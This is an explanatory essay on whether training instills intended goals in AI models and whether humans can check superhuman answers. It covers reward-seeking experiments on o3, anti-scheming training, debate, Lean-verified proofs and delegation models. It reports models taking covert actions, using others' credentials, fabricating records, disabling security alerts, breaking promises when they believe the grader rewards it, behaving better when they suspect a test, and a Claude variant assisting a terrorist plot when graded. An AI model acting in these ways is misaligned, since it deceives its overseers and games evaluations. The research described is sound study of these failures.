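The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, makes a more general argument, which divides the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Suppose developers train an AI to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. An AI that predicts plaid will score badly, and more data and computing power will probably correct the mistake. AIs built in quite different ways will make similar predictions, because they all have to match the same sky.

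Yudkowsky and Soares argue that systems' predictions converge as they become more accurate, but that systems don't converge on the same goals as they get better at steering toward outcomes. Two equally able generals, for example, can fight on opposite sides of a war.

They support the distinction with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, it shows that anyone who pursues some outcomes over others without waste acts as if they had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Observation can correct the probabilities, but the theorem doesn't limit which outcomes the utility function values.

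Critics often reply that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to understand what people meant. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this. What people want is a fact about the world, so an AI that gets better at prediction will also get better at predicting it. But that knowledge will change what the AI does only if its goal depends on what people want. Many people, for example, understand that natural selection favored large families and use contraception anyway.

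Instructing the machine to do whatever people really mean does not solve this problem, because the instruction works only if the machine already acts on the intended meaning of its instructions. The designer has to get it to do that without the more capable machine's help, since the machine will already have some goal by the time it understands people well enough to help.

This argument shows that making a system more capable does not by itself give it the goal its developers want, but not that training directed at that goal will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think it should be possible in principle to build AIs that steer toward outcomes people want, but hard in practice, partly because any simple score for whether an AI is trying to do so can be gamed.

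### Goals written in words

AI companies train their models toward stated goals. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how the companies' models should behave, including what to do when instructions conflict.

Anthropic published its first constitution in 2023, drawing on sources that included the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the first stage of training, a model answered a question, criticized its answer using one of the constitution's principles and rewrote it, and the developers trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model used the principles to judge which of two answers was better, and those judgments supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* points out that the constitution was an input to training, not a statement of how the finished model behaves.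 The principles affect the model's weights only through the examples and rewards used in training.

There is nevertheless good reason to expect better results with language models than in CoinRun. The game-playing network began with no concept of a coin, whereas a language model has learned from human writing what people mean by honesty or a promise before anyone trains it to be honest. Training may only have to connect the model's behavior to a concept it already has.

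Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to write insecure code, and it began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as advising a bored user to try taking expired medications. Yudkowsky and others speculated that this was good news, because the effects of training on a few kinds of good behavior might also spread.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education to encourage traits that included truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the fields they had trained in, and kept the gains under adversarial pressure. This is evidence that training on examples can produce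 good behavior well beyond the situations those examples cover.

Researchers have also measured how well models follow written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' published guidelines, using the developers' own models as judges. It found compliance gaps of up to 20%. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding information. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

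Those improvements are large, but the trained models' outputs also mentioned the possibility of a test more often. Schoen and colleagues found that awareness of a possible test itself reduced covert actions, so the figures may overstate how much the models would improve in ordinary use.

Awareness does not always have that effect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about how someone might be evaluating them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. The post gives no overall rate of compliance with the Model Spec.

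AI agents that OpenAI uses to search for misbehavior found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, or invented replacement records without telling the user. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on the chat service Slack, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. The last failure looks like a misunderstanding, which better prediction might correct. The invented records are harder to explain that way. A count of rule violations would treat both failures alike, even though they have different implications for whether a model has the goal its developers stated.

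### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A good score also doesn't show whether a model has learned the intended goal. Suppose one model does what its developers intend and another does whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and tests for it by changing what models believe about the grader and observing whether their behavior changes too.

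The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. They could not just put this information in the prompt, because some models treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user, expecting the real graders to reward that. The documents never described AI models acting on the information, because a model might then have copied the behavior.

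The effect of changing one belief was hard to interpret. In early trials, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, and the model then learned from invented documents that EU law favored a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. A model might similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and do that for the users' sake.

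Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs about two parties who disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a style *f* and the developer prefers its opposite. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader favors it − rate of *f* when the developer favors it.

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the developer. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so little else should have favored one style over the other.

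To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. That model's grader gap averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

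The main experiment used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to every authority in its documents.

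Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task turned out to require the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, depending on what the documents had led it to believe.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
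| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and by about 68 for the late one. The late version usually kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have thought it fairly trustworthy.

These results have limits. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, covers mostly coding tasks and makes no claim about other kinds of work. The invented documents may also have affected behavior in other ways. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, and the researchers suspect this is because both kept mentioning honesty. Above all, the tested versions had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how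 OpenAI's released o3 would behave.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The result shows that this training does not always make a model more reward-seeking. Olmo 3 probably had far less of it than o3, which could explain why the results differ, but so could other differences between the models.

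An experiment at Anthropic suggests that reward-seeking can stay confined to tasks that look graded. According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated on many tasks that resembled its training. In ordinary conversation it behaved no worse than the usual version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would help with such requests if a prompt stated that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

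This result partly supports both sides. Hundreds of chances to cheat did not make the model hostile to people in general, which is a better outcome than the experiment with insecure code suggested. But its good behavior depended on whether it treated a situation as a graded task, a condition no one had written into its goals.

### Which traits spread during training

Experiments on finished models show what training produced but not why. Several researchers have tried to explain it by treating the possible behaviors of a model like a population in which some traits become more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In its simplest form,

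change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z measures the trait, w is reproductive success, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to be high together.

For example, suppose a model considers what the grader rewards in 20% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the rest succeed 50% of the time, for an average of 52%. In a simplified form of training, each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its success rate. The covariance between considering the grader and succeeding is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52, or 0.016. Dividing by the average success rate of 0.52 gives an increase of about 3 percentage points in one round, from 20% to 23%. After 20 rounds, the model would consider the grader in about 91% of its attempts.

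Under the equation, a trait can become more common without causing the success. In *Trait Hitchhiking*'s simplest experiment, rewards depended only on the quality of an action, and the researchers added a trait that tended to accompany quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait still became more common, and it became rarer when it tended to accompany low quality instead. A developer can therefore reinforce a tendency that the grader never measures, just as the CoinRun researchers reinforced running to the right. If no action shows the trait, training has nothing to select and cannot change how common it is.

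*Physics of RL* used a mathematical model to argue that more varied training is more likely to favor reward-seeking over other ways to score well. Suppose that a narrow trick that works in one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and that the training budget is enough to double the likelihood of a successful strategy 20 times. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies gain equally and the trick stays ahead. If the budget is split evenly across four kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only five doublings. Reward-seeking works in all four and gets all 20, so it ends up about 33 times as likely as any one of the tricks.

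*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers tested it on several training setups. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

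If that is right, varied training can prevent the mistake in CoinRun while encouraging a different one. Moving the coin around stops a network from learning to run to the right, but it does not penalize a network for learning what the grader rewards.

But doing what the developers intend also works across many tasks, so variety alone does not determine which of the two strategies training favors. Their scores differ only where the grader is wrong. Suppose that 5% of training tasks reward something other than what the developers intended. A model that always pursues the intended result is rewarded on 95% of tasks, while a perfect reward-seeker is rewarded on all of them. Under the simplified rule above, the likelihood of reward-seeking relative to pursuing the intended result grows by about 5% per round, or by a factor of about 169 over 100 rounds. Reward-seeking could therefore start out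 100 times less likely and still end up more likely.

With perfect graders, the two strategies would earn the same rewards and neither would gain on the other. The outcome would then depend on how likely each was to begin with. Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model" predicts an AI system's motivations from how well they lead to their own selection and how likely they were beforehand. The developers' case depends heavily on this initial likelihood. They hope that training models on a constitution or a model specification will make the intended motivation much more likely than its rivals before reinforcement learning can favor the others.

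### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would apply the grader test to models with full safety training and repeat it as they receive more reinforcement learning. If training instills written goals as developers hope, these models should side with users and developers even when they believe the grader rewards something else, and more reinforcement learning should not weaken this tendency. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training should often change a model's behavior only where it expects grading, and more capable models should not do better just because they understand people better.

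One encouraging result would not justify confidence, because a model can follow its developers' wishes in coding but not in other work, and a more capable model may recognize the invented documents as false. Confidence would require evidence from many kinds of tasks, tests that models do not recognize as tests, and records of what training actually rewarded, which outsiders can see only with the developers' cooperation.

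In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations work inside the company. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's task includes checking whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to work secretly against their developers' intentions. In December, Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research and a co-author of both 2026 studies with OpenAI, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had limited the review to part of one model's training.

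OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and can ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, think the access is insufficient and expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

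## Checking an answer one could not have found

A designer who is unsure what a system was searching for can still examine the answer it returns, as mathematicians can examine a proof written in Lean. How much this helps depends on whether judging an answer takes less skill, time or knowledge than finding it.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, has an exact version of this idea. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class P if a program can answer it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a program can check within such a limit. Filling in a large Sudoku may take many attempts, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that no number repeats in any row, column or box.

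Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the difference using a judge H, who can carry out only quick checks. The judge can answer a question q in P unaided. A question in NP has the form

∃x: H(q, x),

where ∃x means "there is an x such that". The optimizer finds x, and the judge checks it.

Whether some round trip through the 15 cities is shorter than a given length is a question of this kind, with the tour as x, but a tour is not enough evidence that it is the shortest of all. In chess, the claim that White can force a win means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on:

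∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

The evidence has to cover every reply Black might make. If Black has 30 possible replies on each of ten turns, there are about 590 trillion lines of play. Questions of this form, with a reasonable limit on the number of turns, make up the class PSPACE, which contains NP and probably much more.

Nobody has proved that finding evidence is harder than checking it, even within NP; this is the P versus NP problem. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that researchers had considered this conjecture a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

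The theory also covers only questions with an exact test, and it describes how difficulty grows with a problem's size, not whether a particular person can check a particular answer.

### How often checking is easier

Most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday cases. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) notes that Instagram took engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of just passed or failed.

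Wei does not think checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Even in the Instagram example, a visitor can see that photos load, but not whether a stranger could read everyone's private messages.

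John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that checking an answer is not, in general, easier than finding one. In his example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, since a blank program will do, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, replied that a customer doesn't have to accept every program. If he asked for one that stops and couldn't tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall would need very precise instruments to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches, but they can ask for a taller one.

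Requiring evidence with an answer can make the answer much easier to check. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also provides the factors, checking is easy.

Wentworth's better argument was about requirements that must hold for every possible input, especially when someone may be trying to fool the checker. Software is secure only if no input lets an attacker in. Someone who wants to hide a weakness can concentrate on one spot, while the checker has to inspect everything. Christiano answered that even a hard-to-find weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that other AI systems could point it out. He asked for an example of a weakness that stays hard to confirm after it has been explained.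 Wentworth replied that people would seldom notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

Another participant pointed out that confirming each reported flaw also doesn't show that no others remain. If a program has ten flaws and a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%. A second, independent reviewer of equal skill raises that chance to 90%, but a flaw designed to escape the first reviewer may well escape the second.

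Engineers often avoid the problem by restricting what they have to check. Many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, because it is hard to be sure that it is harmless. They offer a simpler formatting language that allows little that is harmful. The designer of an optimizer can likewise reject any answer without evidence in an easily checked form. This supports Christiano's position, but it means giving up good answers that nobody can justify in that form. It also doesn't help much with a requirement such as "this plan has no harmful consequences", which nobody knows how to state in such a form.

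### A tool that only shows plans

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping people in charge by building AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. He imagined a far more capable program that would work out what the user wants, predict the result of each possible action and display the best one. It would also break that action into parts and show predictions for different times and assumptions.

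Yudkowsky replied the same year that such a program would need most of the same parts as an agent, including an accurate model of the world and of what the user wants, and that it could not examine every action. He used Rubik's Cube to show how much a planner might have to do. Anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube, but researchers took about 30 years to establish that some positions need 20 moves and to find a method that solves every position in at most 20. A planner that improved on such work would have to do original research.

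His most important objection was that the user may be unable to judge the plan. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible lines of play. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

The protein is a weaker example than the pawn move, because a laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape, and doctors can then test it on a few patients and stop if it harms them. People can check many physical designs this way without understanding them. But a war plan can't be tested this way, so the user has to judge it before seeing the results.

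Requiring the plan to be understandable creates another problem, because the program then searches for explanations that have a certain effect on the user. A reader of the exchange imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and close, predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, and counts the disease as gone at no cost. Displaying information is also an action, so a tool that only displays plans still needs the right criterion.

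Yudkowsky also noted that most software acts without human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without input from the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Requiring people to approve each step would remove most of the benefit of automation.

Karnofsky's proposal still has an advantage, because users can reject a bad plan before its execution does any harm. This protects them from plans they recognize as bad and from plans they can't judge but reject out of caution.

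### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

A chess player who can't see why a pawn move is good still knows every rule that makes it good, and could work out the reason with enough time. In other cases, the person lacks facts as well as time. Arbital uses the term "strongly cognitively uncontainable" for an agent that can exploit facts the person doesn't know.

For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand a plan to run cold river water over surfaces inside it, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and the gas then gives off heat outdoors and turns into a liquid. The liquid evaporates at low pressure inside the house and absorbs heat from the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects a liquid's boiling point could study every pipe in the drawing and still have no reason to expect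 the room to get cooler.

The example depends on showing the drawing without running the machine or explaining it. If somebody built the machine and switched it on, the eleventh-century owner would feel the house cool within minutes, so they could check that it works long before they understood how.

That test covers only the effect the owner thought to look for. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because they were safer in a home than the poisonous gases used before. Chemists did not realize until 1974 that these compounds could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Millions of people had correctly concluded that their refrigerators worked, but they could not have discovered the danger to ozone by checking the temperature.

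### Proofs that people believed before they understood them

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that people can check answers they could not have found, though a checked proof may still take a long time to understand. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much flipping it tends to change the result. They conjectured that if the results vary by at least a fixed amount, some bit has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of the polynomial's degree, however many bits there are.

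The conjecture matters for quantum computing because, if it is true, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum algorithm by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly affect the result. A quantum computer therefore could not answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

Even proofs written by people are hard to check by reading. As Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof but withdrew it after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

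In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof by a nonpublic Anthropic model running in the company's research system. The proof shows that some bit has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and two independent implementations of Lean checked the final theorems. Lean did not check the written paper, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, because errors can enter there.

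In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he did not yet understand the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition. The two reasons support each other, because Lean is much less likely than a reader to miss a faulty step, while a reader who knows the subject can tell whether the theorem is the intended one.

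People can also check an answer without understanding it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked a GPT-6 model what one component was for, it assembled the answer from claims scattered across the paper.

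Some proofs are far easier to follow than to find. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that finding Hao Huang's 2019 proof of that conjecture was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than understanding it. The Unique Games proof does not seem to be far easier to follow than to find. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on the certificate, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere has to understand them.

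### When the checker is wrong

Outside formal proof, people often check an answer by comparing it with one they already trust. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

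Chandra and colleagues had first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they examined these cases with the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, Astra's answer was right each time. The experts could recognize their mistakes once a different answer gave them reason to look.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists audited questions from three benchmarks drawn from public sources, on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 148 of 152 cases to faulty questions, reference solutions or grading, and four to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and an automatic grader gave it no credit because the reference solution expressed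 the same value as √6P/18.

As a model improves, the answer key alone is wrong in a larger share of their disagreements. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and its errors are independent of the model's. If the model is wrong on 400 questions, the two disagree on about 430, assuming they never give the same wrong answer. Only the key is wrong in 30 of these, or 7%. If a better model is wrong on just 20 questions, it disagrees with the key on about 69, and only the key is wrong in 49 of them, or 71%.

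Designers should still check a strong model's answer when it disagrees with theirs. In both projects, experts reworked the disputed problems and found out which answer was right. Checking only disagreements misses mistakes that the answer key and the model share. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so the score doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

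If people can learn from an optimizer, they may become better judges of its answers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Researchers looked for directions in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network that separated the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered. They treated each direction as a possible concept and kept it only if it passed two tests. Positions illustrating the concept had to help a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in new positions, and the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test alone removed 97.6% of the candidates.

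Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without explanation in words, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
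| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black and then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. The trade works only because the pawn has moved and left Black's king exposed. A strong player can understand this after seeing the moves that follow, even if they would not have found the plan.

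The grandmasters' comments suggest that they could appreciate such plans once they saw them. After studying AlphaZero's solution to another puzzle, one called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles in the last round, or from players learning to look for stranger moves in general. The result also applies only to ideas that the filter selected as teachable, and most of what AlphaZero has learned may be harder to teach.

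### Letting two models argue

Irving and colleagues proposed a way for people to judge answers that they could not check alone. Two AI systems each give an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The method depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

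For example, suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know everything about either place, because each system has a reason to raise the point that most damages the other's case.

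Counting primes shows how a debate can reduce a large claim to a small one. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. Suppose one debater claims there are 78,499. It must then give a count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to its total, so at least one is false. The other debater points to a false count, and they split that half again. After at most 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a debate of this kind can settle any question in PSPACE, even though the judge can do only quick checks.

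Perfect play may require far more computation than any real debater can do, so a liar could win by making claims that take too much work to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

In a small first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the six pixels to reveal.

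Later experiments with people usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their final judgments correlated with the truth at 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started lower, so the two groups ended only about 9 points apart. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. When weaker language models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to decline. This is a problem for using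 debate widely because people don't have time to judge every debate, and Irving and colleagues had hoped trained models could judge most of them.

Consultancy is also easy to beat, because researchers usually assign the adviser a position, and that position is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate as the advisers improved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend, is a fairer comparison.

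Debate has done best when the debaters can show the judge evidence the judge lacks, such as quotes from a text that only they can read. Gains over consultancy have been smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge may have all the information but be unable to follow the reasoning. Irving and colleagues say the evidence must also be impossible to fake. For example, debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody shows the judge the coin.

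A debate about the air conditioner would have the same limit. If one debater told the eleventh-century judge that squeezing a gas makes it hot and the other denied it, the judge could not settle the matter by listening. An honest debater would have to find something the judge can test, such as how wet skin feels in a breeze, or whether a tube gets warm when somebody repeatedly pushes a tight plunger into it.

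## When delegating the search is worth it

A check that misses some bad answers may still be good enough if bad answers are rare or do little harm. Whether to delegate depends on several quantities, which a designer can combine in one inequality.

Let V be the value of a good answer from the optimizer, and v the value of the best answer the designer could find alone. Let q be the chance that the optimizer's answer serves the designer's real aim, and L the loss from acting on an answer that does not. A check costs k and catches a share c of the bad answers. If a rejected answer is worth nothing, the designer should delegate when

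qV − (1 − q)(1 − c)L − k > v.

Here qV is the average gain from good answers, and (1 − q)(1 − c)L is the average loss from bad answers that pass the check.

Suppose a company's own plan would save it $60,000, while a good plan from an optimizer would save $100,000. The optimizer's plan is good 90% of the time, but a bad one would lose the company $1 million. In thousands of dollars, V = 100, v = 60, q = 0.9 and L = 1,000. Without a check, delegating is worth 90 − 100 = −10, an average loss of $10,000. With a check that costs $5,000, delegating is better than the company's own plan only if the check catches more than 75% of the bad plans.

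The inequality is too strict in one way, because a company that rejects the optimizer's plan can usually go back to its own. With that fallback, the check has to catch only about 71% of the bad plans. But the inequality assumes that the check never rejects a good plan. If the check rejects one good plan in ten and a rejected plan is worth nothing, it has to catch more than 84% of the bad ones.

### Better optimizers and larger losses

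Without a check, the inequality limits how often the optimizer can fail:

1 − q < (V − v)/(V + L).

In the example, the limit is 40/1,100, or about 3.6%. If a better optimizer doubles the value of a good plan to $200,000, but its plans are so ambitious that a bad one loses $10 million, the limit falls to 140/10,200, or about 1.4%. The better optimizer has to be more than twice as reliable to be worth using unchecked.

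Delegating the search to a more capable optimizer may or may not be worth it. Greater ability removes some mistakes, but q can fall if stronger search exploits a flaw in the criterion or if training gave the system a different goal. The check may also get worse, because bad answers may become harder to recognize. SpecBench's fake compiler, for example, passed nearly all of the visible tests. A designer therefore has to measure c on the answers this optimizer produces.

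Designers can estimate q from the optimizer's record. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 3.6% of the time, they need about 80 good answers in a row. For a limit of 1.4%, they need about 220, and if a bad plan could lose $1 billion, they need more than 20,000. The record also has to come from similar tasks, because it can be badly misleading when conditions change, as KataGo's losses to weak opponents show.

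For some decisions, nobody can credibly estimate L, the worst loss. The designer can sometimes limit the loss instead, for example by trying a plan in one warehouse before using it in all of them. If the designer can neither estimate nor limit it, the inequality can't be used to decide whether to delegate, and choosing a convenient number for L only hides this.

### Limiting what the agent may choose

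Economists studied delegation long before anyone could delegate much to an AI. In their models, a principal delegates an action or a search to an agent, who knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. In many of these models, the principal cannot pay the agent to behave better and can only decide which choices to allow.

The economist Bengt Holmström analyzed this problem in 1977. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) reports that he assumed the permitted choices form an unbroken range, and showed that the principal should widen that range when the agent is better informed or has preferences closer to the principal's.

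For example, suppose a coding agent decides how many hours of testing each new program gets. It can tell how much testing a program needs, but it always prefers 10 hours less than the owner would want. Its preferred number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the owner cannot tell which programs need more. The owner can set a minimum. Semenov's formula for the best limit is

θ* = b + E(θ | θ ≤ θ*),

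where θ is the agent's preferred number, b is the 10-hour difference, and E(θ | θ ≤ θ*) is the average of the agent's preferred numbers below the limit. The solution is 20 hours. When the agent would have chosen less than that, its preferred number averages 10, so the owner's averages 20, which is what the minimum requires.

In the model, the loss from a choice is the square of its distance from what the owner wants. If the owner gives every program the same 60 hours, the average loss is 833. Letting the agent choose freely reduces it to 100, and adding the minimum reduces it to 87. Most of the benefit comes from using what the agent knows. But if the owner's and agent's preferences differed by 50 hours, the best minimum would be 100, which would leave the agent no choice.

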